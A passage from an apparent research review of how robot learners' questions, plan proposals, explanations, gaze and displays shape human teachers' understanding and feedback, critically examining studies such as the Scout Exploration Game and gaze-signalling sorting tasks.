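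Those ratings measure how revealing the questions felt. A second study, with ten new people, tested whether they understood what the robot had learned. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve questions, people who had taught the informative robot were undecided about whether it had learned each of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined robot, they recognised that it had learned about the shelf and the position but not the cup (p < .001).

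In the other task, people taught the arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. The arm was usually ready after two to four questions. With the informative robot, people never became confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve questions. They stopped teaching the combined robot after about six.

The paper's most practical result is that people answered perhaps three unnecessary questions from the combined robot before deploying it, and about nine from the informative one. The difference came from people's better mental model of the combined robot, since both robots learned quickly enough to be deployed much earlier. Habibian and colleagues describe this as encouraging people to "trust and deploy" the robot, but the study measured deployment, which is a form of reliance, and doesn't report a separate trust score.

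The studies don't show that people gave better answers. The combined robot learned about as well as the informative one, and an owner who understands the robot better still picks whichever movement they prefer. Multiple-choice questions give owners little chance to use that understanding, because they can't tell the arm that it has misunderstood or show it a better example. Each study involved only ten people and no more than a few features per task. Nobody tested whether people would notice that a robot had confidently learned the wrong thing. The robot that couldn't learn about the cup remained unsure about it, and its questions could show this, but a preference missing from the robot's list of features would not affect its questions at all.

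### What the teacher assumes about the robot

In the reading model, people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned. They might instead expect the robot to ask whatever will teach it the most, in which case an informative question needn't mislead them. Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, built a simulated teacher with this expectation. It searches for the learner's belief that would make the questions as informative as possible.

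In their example, a car website asks a buyer to choose between pairs of cars at different prices. The website wrongly believes that the buyer almost certainly belongs to a group that wants cheap used cars. After seeing five questions, a simulated buyer could work out this belief. It then chooses a teaching example that compares a car at the price the website expects with one at the price the buyer wants. A simulated buyer that draws no conclusions from the questions chooses two cars close to the right price, which does less to correct the mistake.

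When the website's belief was split between two groups the buyer might belong to, the simulated buyer needed 20 questions to identify both groups and detect the split. Even then, it couldn't always recover the exact belief.

No people took part, and price was the only feature. The participants in Habibian and colleagues' second study evidently didn't read questions this way, since they were still undecided about everything after twelve informative questions. They might have done better if someone had explained how the robot chose its questions. Adding an explanation would be easier than redesigning the questions, and it is worth testing.

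Keurulainen and colleagues also suggest that a robot should sometimes ask a question just to convey what it believes, much as a person might ask "is this not how it is?" The listener has to recognise that the speaker isn't seeking information. One clue is that the answer would be obvious whatever the speaker believed, so a learner who wanted information would have no reason to ask.

### Questions that visibly improve

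Dennler and colleagues approached the same problem without modelling the teacher's beliefs. Their robot keeps a distribution over possible behaviours, centred on what the person seems to like. Before each question, it samples many behaviours from the distribution, sorts them into one group per option, and shows the behaviour at the centre of each group, so the options are easy to tell apart. The person ranks the options, and the distribution shifts towards the highest-ranked ones, so the next set should suit the person better.

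Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to make happy, sad and angry gestures, by ranking three behaviours at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the new method 5.18 for adapting to their input, compared with 4.48 for questions chosen by information gain (p = .009). They clearly preferred the new method overall, but didn't find its questions significantly easier to answer. They noticed the difference in adaptation even though they could check progress more directly at any time, by pressing a button to see the robot's predicted best behaviour.

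A robot that seems to adapt hasn't necessarily learned more. Dennler and colleagues couldn't observe people's true preferences, so they checked accuracy in simulations, scoring how closely the robot's estimate matched the real weights on a scale from −1 to 1. With four features, information gain averaged 0.93 over 30 rounds, compared with 0.88 for the method that makes improvement visible. With 32 features, information gain scored 0.37 compared with 0.52, and it took six seconds to choose each question instead of a few thousandths of a second. Making improvement visible therefore reduces accuracy somewhat on simple tasks but may not on complicated ones.

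### Questions that improve the teaching

None of these studies shows that people teach better because of what a question reveals. This is easier to test when the robot asks for demonstrations, because people can do them well or badly. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) had a robot ask first for demonstrations that start close to the goal, then for harder ones that start further away. Many other methods ask for demonstrations wherever the robot is most unsure, so the person has to keep adjusting to new situations.

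In a study with 26 people, the gradual requests took less of their time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another active method. People also taught better afterwards without the robot's guidance, in both familiar and new tasks. This may be because they had better practice, rather than a better mental model of the robot. The difficulty rises by a fixed step with each request, whether or not the robot has mastered the previous one, so a harder request is only weak evidence of what the robot has learned.

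A robot can also say what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot first looks for features that people's demonstrations have taught poorly. If someone carrying a cup is careful to keep it upright but isn't paying attention to the laptop on the table, the cup's angle hardly changes between demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop varies a lot. The distance might also vary because the person doesn't care about the laptop, so the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance and asks for more demonstrations.

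Twelve people gave new demonstrations after hearing this explanation, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, or with no guidance. Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation improved what the robot had learned, raising its performance by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards. Demonstrations given after watching the robot lowered its performance by 0.016, and those given without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The explanation didn't reduce people's workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it.

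Most of this gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot gave it more weight when learning from people's demonstrations, on the assumption that they were concentrating on it. Without this adjustment, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered performance by 0.017, about as much as those in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But people's behaviour did change. Most of those who heard an explanation reported concentrating on the feature it named, while those who watched the robot's plan often misjudged which feature was the problem.

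The same researchers, Merker, Walker and Bobu, then combined explanations with multiple-choice questions in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its estimates for poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects don't matter. This steers its questions towards the poorly taught features. Before each question, it can also name the feature it is uncertain about and ask the person to focus on it.

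Twelve people each answered a robot's ordinary and targeted questions, both with and without an explanation. The researchers told them what the robot was supposed to learn, so that its results could be checked against a known answer. After ten questions, both the targeting and the explanation had improved what the robot learned (p < .001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced participants' workload.

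This is the best evidence in this line of work that showing a robot's uncertainty can lead to better feedback. However, the explanations always named the right feature, and a robot working from its own diagnosis won't always do so. The method also again interprets answers differently after an explanation, treating them as judgements about the named feature alone, so some of the improvement may come from this change in interpretation rather than from people giving better answers.

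Narrowing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but the robot's performance then declined as it asked more questions. The simulated teacher considered only the named feature, so its answers didn't show how much that feature mattered compared with the others. Some real participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot should broaden its explanations as it resolves each uncertainty, but they haven't tested when it should do so or whether changing the instructions halfway through would confuse people.

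## Proposing plans and explaining them

A robot can propose the plan it intends to follow and let its teacher accept or reject it, whereas a multiple-choice question shows movements the robot may never carry out. Yuan and colleagues tested such proposals, with and without explanations, in the Scout Exploration Game.

### The Scout Exploration Game

The game runs in a web browser. The player commands three robot scouts that must find a safe route across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close enough to see them. Some tiles hold gold bricks, and others hold devices wired together into suspicious circuits, which may be bombs.

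The scouts have four goals along the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. These goals conflict, because a detour to pick up gold takes time. Before the game starts, the player receives a value function that divides 100% among the four goals. Of the seven possible value functions, four have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except collecting gold. The scouts don't know the player's percentages, so they start by giving every goal 25%.

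Neither side can do the job alone. The scouts can see the tiles around them but don't know what matters, while the player knows what matters but can't steer the scouts. Each round goes as follows:

1. The scouts observe nearby tiles and make a joint plan using their current weights.
2. Each scout proposes its part of the plan, which appears as a coloured route on the player's map.
3. The player accepts or rejects each route and rates how satisfying the scouts' communication was.
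4. The scouts update their shared weights. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. If the player rejected its route, it makes a new plan with the updated weights and carries it out without asking again.

Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round. Otherwise, players could have effectively steered the scouts themselves by rejecting routes until they saw the one they wanted. A game lasted about 16 rounds, so the scouts had to learn from roughly 48 yes-or-no answers.

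### Why the scouts propose their best plan

There are far too many possible plans to check every one, so the scouts use rules of thumb to generate a smaller set. They simulate each of these plans on many guesses about the hidden tiles, average the results for each goal, and propose the plan with the highest total score under their current weights.

A made-up example with two routes shows how a proposal can reveal that the weights are wrong. Each result is on a scale from 0 to 1.

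| Route | Time saved | Devices investigated | Map explored | Gold collected | Score with 25% on each goal | Score with 70% on time and 10% on each other goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Detour past a circuit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

At the start of the game, a scout that weights its four goals equally proposes the detour. A player whose mission puts 70% of the weight on time can see that this is the wrong choice and reject it. If the other three goals stay equal to one another, the scout switches to the direct route once its weight on time passes 40%.

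Yuan and colleagues decided against proposing the most informative plan, because it is usually the one the scouts are least sure about. They argued that proposing it would make the scouts seem unreliable and give the player a false idea of the scouts' values, much as the dish-stacking arm's questions misled its owner. If the scouts always propose their best plan, and all three routes ignore the suspicious devices, a player who cares about bombs will notice the mistake and correct it. The scouts also get the job done by following the proposals the player accepts.

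But this rule reveals an error only if the error changes which plan ranks highest. In the example, a scout that gives time a weight of 45% and one that gives it 90% both propose the direct route, so the player can't tell them apart. And if the map has no suspicious devices within reach, no proposal can show how much weight the scouts give them.

### How the scouts explain a proposal

Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of the game, which differed only in what the player saw:

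- **Proposals only:** a plain sentence accompanied each route, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory."
- **Brief explanations:** the sentence also gave the route's main benefit, for example that it was in the top 1% of the routes considered for saving time.
- **Full explanations:** a separate panel added the costs, for example that the scout wanted to "save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection". It also described how the scouts' weights were changing.

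The program builds an explanation by filling in sentence templates with information from the planner. This information includes what the scouts have observed, what they believe about the map and their current weights. Each template has labels for features such as whether it compares the plan with an alternative or names a target.

The program chooses a template by estimating which kinds of explanation the player finds useful. It updates this estimate after every round, based on the player's satisfaction rating. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a standard method for tracking something that changes over time and can be observed only indirectly. So a player who gives low ratings to one style of explanation should start to see others.

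Some templates are shortened versions of messages the player has already seen. Yuan and colleagues took this idea from research on how gestures develop between animals. For example, a young chimpanzee that raises its arm before hitting a playmate may later use the raised arm alone as an invitation to play. Similarly, a scout can drop part of an explanation once the player knows what that part means.

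Both groups that received explanations got ones adapted to the ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the adaptation helped. Testing that would require another group whose explanations weren't adapted.

### What the scouts and the players learned

The participants were students at two University of California campuses who received course credit. They had to pass a test on the rules before playing. Yuan and colleagues analysed 135 of them, 45 in each group. All the scouts learned by the same level-2 rule, so any difference in what they learned had to come from the players' answers.

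Yuan and colleagues measured this learning by comparing the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. Four goals make six pairs. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, all divided by six. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
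|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' ranking and the true one | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Pairs of goals in the right order, if there are no ties | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Did players' estimates of the scouts' values improve during the game? | No (p = .776) | Yes (p = .002) | Yes (p = .007) |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

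The scouts learned more from players who received explanations (p < .001), but brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in their effect. Scouts that only made proposals learned rather little, since guessing would put half the pairs in the right order.

The percentages are only a rough guide, because some of the true value functions contain ties. Suppose one goal is dominant and the other three matter equally. Scouts that find the dominant goal but give the others slightly different weights score only 0.5 on this formula, or about 0.7 on a version that adjusts for ties. Some scouts' estimates may therefore be more accurate than the table suggests. The measure also ignores the size of the weights, so a scout that puts 30% on the most important goal can score as well as one that puts 70% on it.

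Every two rounds, the players also estimated the scouts' current values by setting four sliders. Players who saw only proposals were no better at this at the end of the game than at the start. From halfway through, players who saw full explanations were more accurate than both other groups. Players who saw brief explanations were more accurate than those who saw only proposals, but the difference wasn't clear until the end.

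The scouts proposed their best plans so that players could see what they valued, but after about 15 rounds of proposals alone, the players' estimates hadn't improved at all. This casts some doubt on the proposal rule. One likely reason for the result is that a route is hard to interpret. A scout heading for an unexplored corner might be exploring, looking for gold or taking what it thinks is a short cut, and the player has to judge three such routes at once. The revealing questions that Habibian and colleagues tested were easier to interpret, because each showed side-by-side movements that differed in only one or two visible ways.

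However, no group received the most informative proposals, so the experiment didn't test whether proposing the best plan is better. The most informative proposals might have left players with an even worse idea of the scouts' values, as Yuan and colleagues expected, but they might also have taught the scouts more.

### Whether understanding caused the better teaching

Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations helped players understand the scouts' values, that this improved their feedback, and that the scouts learned more as a result. The experiment supports the first and last parts of this account, since explanations improved both the players' estimates of the scouts' values and the scouts' learning. It doesn't show that the better estimates caused the better learning.

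The timing suggests that the players' better understanding of the scouts may not have caused the scouts to learn more. A quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds, the scouts in both explanation groups had already learned more than the scouts that only made proposals. Their estimates then levelled off. The players' estimates of the scouts levelled off much later, halfway through the game with full explanations and three-quarters of the way through with brief ones. So brief explanations improved the scouts' learning long before they measurably improved the players' understanding of what the scouts believed. The sliders might have been too crude to detect an early improvement in that understanding, but the later improvement came after the scouts had learned most of what they would learn.

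A simpler possibility is that explanations helped by stating what each route would achieve. A player whose mission is to save time can accept a route after learning that it is among the fastest 1%, without thinking about the scouts' beliefs. In the level-1 formula, this would raise β₁, the sensitivity that describes how reliably the teacher picks the better option. Brief explanations mostly gave this kind of information, describing the route and only implying that the scouts cared about time.

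An experiment could separate the two possibilities by having the game itself label each route with its effects, without mentioning what the scouts want. If the scouts learned just as much from players who saw these labels, then the players' understanding of the scouts was not what mattered.

The sliders were also an imperfect measure of understanding. The players knew the true values, and some may have set the sliders to those values, assuming the scouts had learned them. These players would have seemed to understand the scouts better in the explanation groups simply because the scouts there had learned more. This could account for part of the advantage of explanations over proposals alone, but not easily for the advantage of full explanations over brief ones, because the scouts in those two groups learned about equally well. However, full explanations described the scouts' weights directly,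 so the sliders partly tested whether players had read the panel.

Yuan and colleagues also left out 13 participants as outliers: four who saw only proposals, two with brief explanations and seven with full ones. They excluded anyone whose score was unusually high or low at any point in the game, and these were the same scores that the experiment was meant to compare. Leaving out the seven would make full explanations look better than they were if most of their scouts had learned badly, and worse if most had learned unusually well. The data are public, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with everyone included.

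### Understanding more without teaching better

Much of this research assumes, as Sanneman and Shah (2021) state in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, that people will teach a robot more efficiently and effectively if they can see the gaps in its understanding of their values. The comparison between brief and full explanations tests this directly. Players with full explanations understood the scouts' values more accurately, but the scouts did not learn significantly more from those players.

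The extra understanding also took time. Players who saw only proposals and players who saw brief explanations both spent a little over 80 seconds on each round, while players who saw full explanations spent about two minutes. Brief explanations therefore improved the scouts' learning while adding almost no time, and full explanations made the game about ten minutes longer without a clear further benefit to the scouts.

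Neither part of this result is very certain. The difference in understanding between brief and full explanations was about half a standard deviation, with p-values between .019 and .031. These would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three groups, which lowers the threshold to about .017. With 45 people in each group, the experiment also had roughly a 40% chance of missing a gain in teaching as large as the gain in understanding. The scouts with full explanations scored slightly higher, so a modest benefit remains possible.

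Yuan and colleagues offer two reasons why better understanding might not have led to better teaching. One is mental overload, since players already had to study the map and judge three proposals, and may have had no attention left for using the extra details. The longer playing times suggest that players did read the details, but reading them is easier than working out what they imply for three separate decisions.

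The other reason is that the feedback was too coarse. Players had only eight possible responses in each round, so they could often find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts. For instance, a player might realise that the scouts value gold slightly too much and devices far too little, but could only respond by rejecting a route. This explanation seems more convincing, and the revealing questions had the same limitation.

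The players may also have judged each route on its merits, as the level-1 formula assumes, without considering how the scouts would learn from the answer. If so, they had little use for knowing what the scouts believed, because a teacher needs to know the learner's beliefs only when choosing feedback for its effect on the learner.

If the feedback was too coarse, full explanations should become more useful when players can adjust the scouts' weights directly or correct them in words. If players were instead overloaded, having them command one scout rather than three should be enough to make full explanations more useful.

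Understanding a robot doesn't automatically help people work alongside it either. Xiaofeng Gao, who led the scout study with Yuan, describes a related experiment in a chapter of the dissertation *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (2022). In the experiment, 202 people watched simulated robots make four movements each and then judged which places each robot could reach. They then cleared a table with the robot, which couldn't reach two of the four objects. To get the best score, people had to pick up those two objects themselves.

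Some people saw movements that the robot had planned specifically to correct their beliefs about its reach. Their judgements were 65% more accurate than those of people who saw one simpler kind of movement, and 32% more accurate than those of people who saw another. Their teams scored significantly higher than those of the first group, but not the second. Across all participants, the correlation between how accurately a person judged the robot's reach and the team's score was 0.20, which is weak for a task where anyone who knew the robot's reach would know exactly what to do. How far people said they could rely on a robot had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well they actually relied on it.

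### Why trust did not change

Every five rounds, the players said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Their answers did not differ significantly between the three groups, although scouts that gave explanations had learned more about what their players wanted.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that trust depends on a robot's social skills as well as its performance, and that one short game may be too little time for people to judge those skills. They also point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. Players therefore had little reason to distrust them, regardless of what the scouts explained.

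Simulations by another group support the second suggestion. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, modelled a person searching a series of sites that might contain a threat. At each site, a robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which keeps the person safe but takes time. The two can weigh safety and speed differently. The simulated person lost trust in a robot with different values when threats were common, but trust in it stayed high when threats were rare.

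This result depends partly on how the simulation defines trust. Trust rises whenever the robot's recommendation turns out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights, and falls otherwise. If there is no threat, a reckless recommendation does no harm, so it doesn't lower trust. Bhat and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. In it, a robot that learned people's values during the task gained more trust than one that did not, provided it started without a good estimate of those values. But they tested people only in a high-risk version of the task, so the claim about low risk is supported only by the simulation.

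If the claim is right, the scout game was a poor test of effects on trust, and its result may not apply to systems that can do serious damage, such as software agents that submit plans for approval. A better test would let the scouts lose the game, for example by setting off a bomb.

### Later evidence and planned work

In the closest thing to an independent check, an experiment by Merker and colleagues, some people watched a robot arm carry out its current plan before they gave new demonstrations. This is the same idea as the scouts' proposal rule, except that people respond with a demonstration instead of a yes or no. Watching the plan helped no more than having no guidance (p = .966), even though the researchers had told everyone the task's four goals and reminded them before each condition.

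Although the two experiments used different robots, tasks and kinds of feedback, people in both gained little from seeing only the robot's best plan. Both also show that a short sentence can help where behaviour alone does not. The explanations in the scout game described what a route would achieve, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot named the feature it was unsure about. That robot's advantage also depended on how it interpreted the demonstrations that followed. Neither experiment shows that people teach better because they have a more accurate overall idea of what a robot believes.

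Yuan and colleagues wrote in their paper that they planned to test whether scouts that learn the player's values better also perform the task better, which their published results don't address. They also wanted to let players ask the scouts what they would do in other circumstances, hoping this would increase trust. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an article from BIGAI, the Beijing institute where several of the researchers worked, Gao said the team hoped to apply the method to more tasks and to physical robots. Yuan gave the example of a household robot that does many chores, where the robot and its owner could carry over what they had learned about each other from one chore to the next. In the study, the scouts and the people teaching them had only one game of about 16 rounds in which to learn.

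## Showing the learner's progress while it is being taught

When a robot learns from demonstrations, it watches the teacher instead of asking a question or proposing a plan for the teacher to respond to, so the teacher sees little of what the robot has learned. Some robots therefore signal their progress during the lesson through where they look, how long they pause, or what they show on a screen.

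### Gaze and pauses

*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example by Thomaz and colleagues, in which people trained a software agent with rewards. Before each action, the agent looked at every object it might use next. The more options it had, the longer it looked around before acting, so a long pause meant it was unsure. During the pause, the teacher could outline the object the agent should use. People who saw the agent's gaze gave more informative rewards, and the agent learned faster.

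Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, adapted this idea to a robot that watches demonstrations. The teacher sorts objects into three bins, and the robot has to learn the sorting rule. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the robot predicts where it will go:

1. For every value function it considers possible, it works out how likely the teacher is to choose each bin.
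2. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the value functions it considers more likely.
3. It looks at the bin with the highest average, and turns its head faster when that average is higher.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 80% to the rule "nearest bin" and 20% to "bin of the same shape". It assumes teachers follow their own rule 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two bins at random. The teacher picks up a square object that lies nearest to bin 1 but matches bin 3. The robot's probability for bin 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so it looks at bin 1, at 73% of its top speed. This shows the teacher that the robot's prediction is wrong. When the object goes into bin 3, the probability of the shape rule rises to about 82%, and the robot will look at the matching bin next time.

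Huang and colleagues first tested the signal online with 87 people, using a virtual learner that moved towards its predicted bin and declared its guess. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught one of three kinds of learner, once without the signal and then once with it.

| Learner | Effect of the signal on people's understanding of the learner | Effect on what the learner learned |
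|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | More accurate for both rules | No difference |
| Started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin | No significant change | Better |
| Lacked a feature it needed for the outer ring | More accurate for the outer ring | Worse |

The signal improved understanding and learning in different groups. People who taught the biased learner responded to the signal by showing it more outer-ring objects, which it got wrong, but their ratings of what it had learned did not become significantly more accurate. A teacher may not need an overall picture of the learner to choose examples this way, because each wrong guess shows which kind to give next.

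Seventeen students then taught a real robot with the same bias. It signalled only by turning its head, and nobody told them what this meant. Nine realised that the gaze reflected the robot's idea of the sorting rule. The others thought it was watching where the object came from, or mistook a glance down at the nearest bin for a nod. The robot learned more with the signal than without it when taught by the nine who understood it (p = .01), but not when taught by the other eight. Hardly anyone noticed that the speed of the head movement varied, which had made no difference to how well people taught in the online study.

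These groups are small, and the researchers could sort people into them only after the lesson. Still, the pattern matches the pilot with Simon, whose gestures helped only the people who read them correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest telling people what the gaze means, which would take one sentence.

### Displays and explanations of what the robot values

A display can help people avoid misreading the robot's next step. Habibian and colleagues tested this in a case study at the end of their 2023 review. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The arm started with a partial idea of the task, and people could stop it at any time and move it to the right position.

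To find out where it was unsure, the arm trained several neural networks on the same examples, each from a different random starting point. The average of their outputs was the next position it would reach for. If the outputs differed by more than a set amount, the arm marked that position as uncertain. Everyone taught the arm in three ways:

- With no display, they had only its movements to go by.
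- With a monitor, they saw its planned positions as spheres, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure.
- With an augmented-reality headset, they saw the positions marked in the workspace itself, and a wristband squeezed their wrist as the arm approached an uncertain one.

With no display, people misjudged which chair leg the arm was working on 35% of the time, so they corrected it as if it were working on another leg. They never made this mistake with the monitor or the headset. The arm also placed the legs more accurately after lessons with the monitor than with no display (p < .05), and most accurately after lessons with the headset (p < .001 against both alternatives).

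The link between understanding the learner and teaching it well is easier to see here than in the scout game. A correction meant for one leg is a bad example if the arm is reaching for another, and a teacher who knows where the arm is heading avoids this mistake. But people needed to know only the arm's next step, which is much less than knowing its overall beliefs about the task. The study also can't show how much the confidence signals helped beyond the planned positions, or how much the wristband helped beyond the headset.

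People reported trusting the arm more with the monitor than with no display. The headset led to the best learning, but the increase in trust with it was not statistically significant. Several people found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

A robot can also explain its value function directly, which tells the teacher about its choices in many situations at once. In "transparent value alignment", an approach developed by Sanneman and Shah, the robot infers what a person values and explains its current estimate, which the person can then correct. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes an experiment with people that tested four measures of how well a person's and a robot's value functions match. The results pointed to two separate components. Feature alignment is whether the person and robot consider the same features and weight them similarly, and policy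 alignment is whether they would behave similarly.

A player in the scout game could predict the route perfectly and still be badly wrong about the weights, because very different weights can lead to the same route. The game's sliders tested only whether players knew the weights.

Sanneman also compared many ways of explaining a value function, while varying how many features it had, how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots there were. Direct and complete explanations tended to increase people's workload. Explanations that summarised the details in broader terms were a promising compromise, provided the summary suited the task and the user. This fits the scout game, where the extra detail took up players' time without a clear benefit to the scouts. Sanneman's findings concern understanding and workload, so they don't show whether people go on to teach better.

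### Correcting the teacher's idea of the learner

When a robot uses gaze, displays or explanations to show what it has learned, the teacher still has to notice any misunderstanding. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to detect misunderstandings automatically by comparing what the teacher meant to teach with what the robot learned.

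Participants taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle like sudoku, played with tokens of different colours, shapes and sizes. In each round they showed it three tokens and typed their intention in up to ten words. The robot could see only the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that colours can be unique. A language model matched the typed intention to the list of concepts, and the program calculated a score:

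mismatch = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned in that round)

If the robot learned nothing, the mismatch was 1. A teacher who wanted to show large tokens but placed three small ones also had a mismatch of 1, because the robot learned "small" instead.

The formula ignores anything the teacher intended but the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher intends to show different shapes and colours, and the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, which means a perfect match. Either the formula or the example must differ from what the program did.

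Richter and colleagues divided 150 people into three groups of 50 and gave everyone up to 25 rounds. One group received feedback based on the mismatch score, another was told only whether the robot had picked up anything in the last round, and the third received neither. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round.

| Feedback | Average result, out of a maximum of 13 | Agreement with "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" (1 to 5) |
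|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the teacher's intention | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

The advantage of mismatch feedback over no feedback is fairly solid (p = .003), but its advantage over simple performance feedback is not. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and the result only just passed the usual threshold of .05. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10.

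People who received mismatch feedback taught more but did not feel that they understood the robot any better. They were also less sure than the performance group how the program calculated their score. Frustration was high in every group, at more than 4 out of 5. Richter and colleagues suggest that mismatch feedback helped because people who meant to teach one concept and accidentally taught another were not rewarded for it, so they had less reason to continue with a mistaken strategy.

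Some of the confusion may have come from the program presenting the score as a running average over all rounds so far. If a teacher's mismatch averaged 0.6 over ten rounds, a perfect eleventh round would lower it only to about 0.55, so the teacher would learn little about what they had just done right.

A learner can also keep an estimate of the teacher's false beliefs about it. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed this in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, because a robot's unhelpful responses can give the teacher false ideas about what the robot knows and how it learns. While a level-2 learner assumes that the teacher knows its current beliefs, a learner with second-order theory of mind estimates what the teacher thinks it believes.

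*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes such a learner, which the same researchers built for a card-sorting game. The teacher knows a rule, such as "red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2", and teaches it by sorting one card at a time. After each card, the learner briefly states what it believes.

Two common biases can make teaching less effective. People tend to choose examples that resemble the rule, so they keep sorting red and blue cards. If the red cards all show diamonds and the blue ones all show ovals, the learner can't tell whether colour or shape matters. People also look for confirmation, so they expect the learner to talk about colour and may overlook a statement about shape that would reveal what it hasn't understood.

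The learner keeps several models of the teacher, with and without these biases. Each model predicts which cards the teacher will sort, and the learner gives more weight to the models that predict correctly. The models also track what the teacher probably thinks the learner knows. If that differs enough from what the learner does know, the learner points out the gap. For example, it may tell a teacher who seems to be teaching a rule about shape that the rule could still depend on how the shapes are filled in. Otherwise, it reports its confidence in one part of the rule.

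Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler ones that had no model of the teacher. The simpler learners could also make two statements about their confidence at once. One did so whenever the second-order model would have made a statement, and the other did so at random. Callaghan and colleagues measured how informative each card was, as a fraction of the most informative card available.

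Both the timing and the content of the statements affected how people taught. After a single statement, people chose more informative cards for the two learners that used the model's timing than for the one that used random timing. After a double statement, they chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others (p < .003 for each). They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the simpler learners).

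People were no more confident that they understood the second-order learner, though. They were also no better at judging when it knew the rule, although they could earn an extra dollar by ending the lesson at that point. The second-order learner may have improved their teaching mainly by showing them which card would be useful next, much as a wrong guess did in the sorting task.

### Effort spent on a robot that is not learning

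All these signals depend on what the learner has learned, but people also respond to signals that do not. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots and compared how often each robot updated what it had learned with how often it appeared to. Some robots never updated anything during the lesson, but their gaze and quick reactions made them seem to be learning. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to suit these robots, but this did not change what the robots would do later.

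In one of the three studies behind this finding, Vollmer and colleagues had 59 people teach a humanoid robot eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge. For half of the actions, the robot copied the person's whole movement, and for the other half it moved the object straight to where the person had put it down. It treated each action the same way however often people demonstrated it.

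People kept trying to correct the robot when it went straight to the end point instead of copying the movement they had shown it. They demonstrated an action 2.64 times on average in that case, compared with 1.56 times when the robot copied the movement. For actions such as window cleaning, where the movement itself matters, the average was 2.99 when the robot went straight to the end point.

The robot's gaze affected people even during their first demonstration of an action. These demonstrations lasted 6.7 seconds on average when the robot stared at a fixed point, 9.0 seconds when it followed the object attentively, and 8.9 seconds when it looked around the relevant places at random. Random gaze contains no information about what a robot has understood, but people slowed down almost as much for it as for attentive gaze.

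Dallas and colleagues plausibly conclude that people infer learning from responsive behaviour. But Vollmer and colleagues had told participants that the robot would try to copy their movements, so it was reasonable to repeat a failed demonstration. The timings and repetitions also measure how people taught, not whether they believed the robot was improving. Most participants gave up after two or three attempts. A household robot that reacted in more varied ways might keep its owner trying for much longer, but these studies didn't test that.

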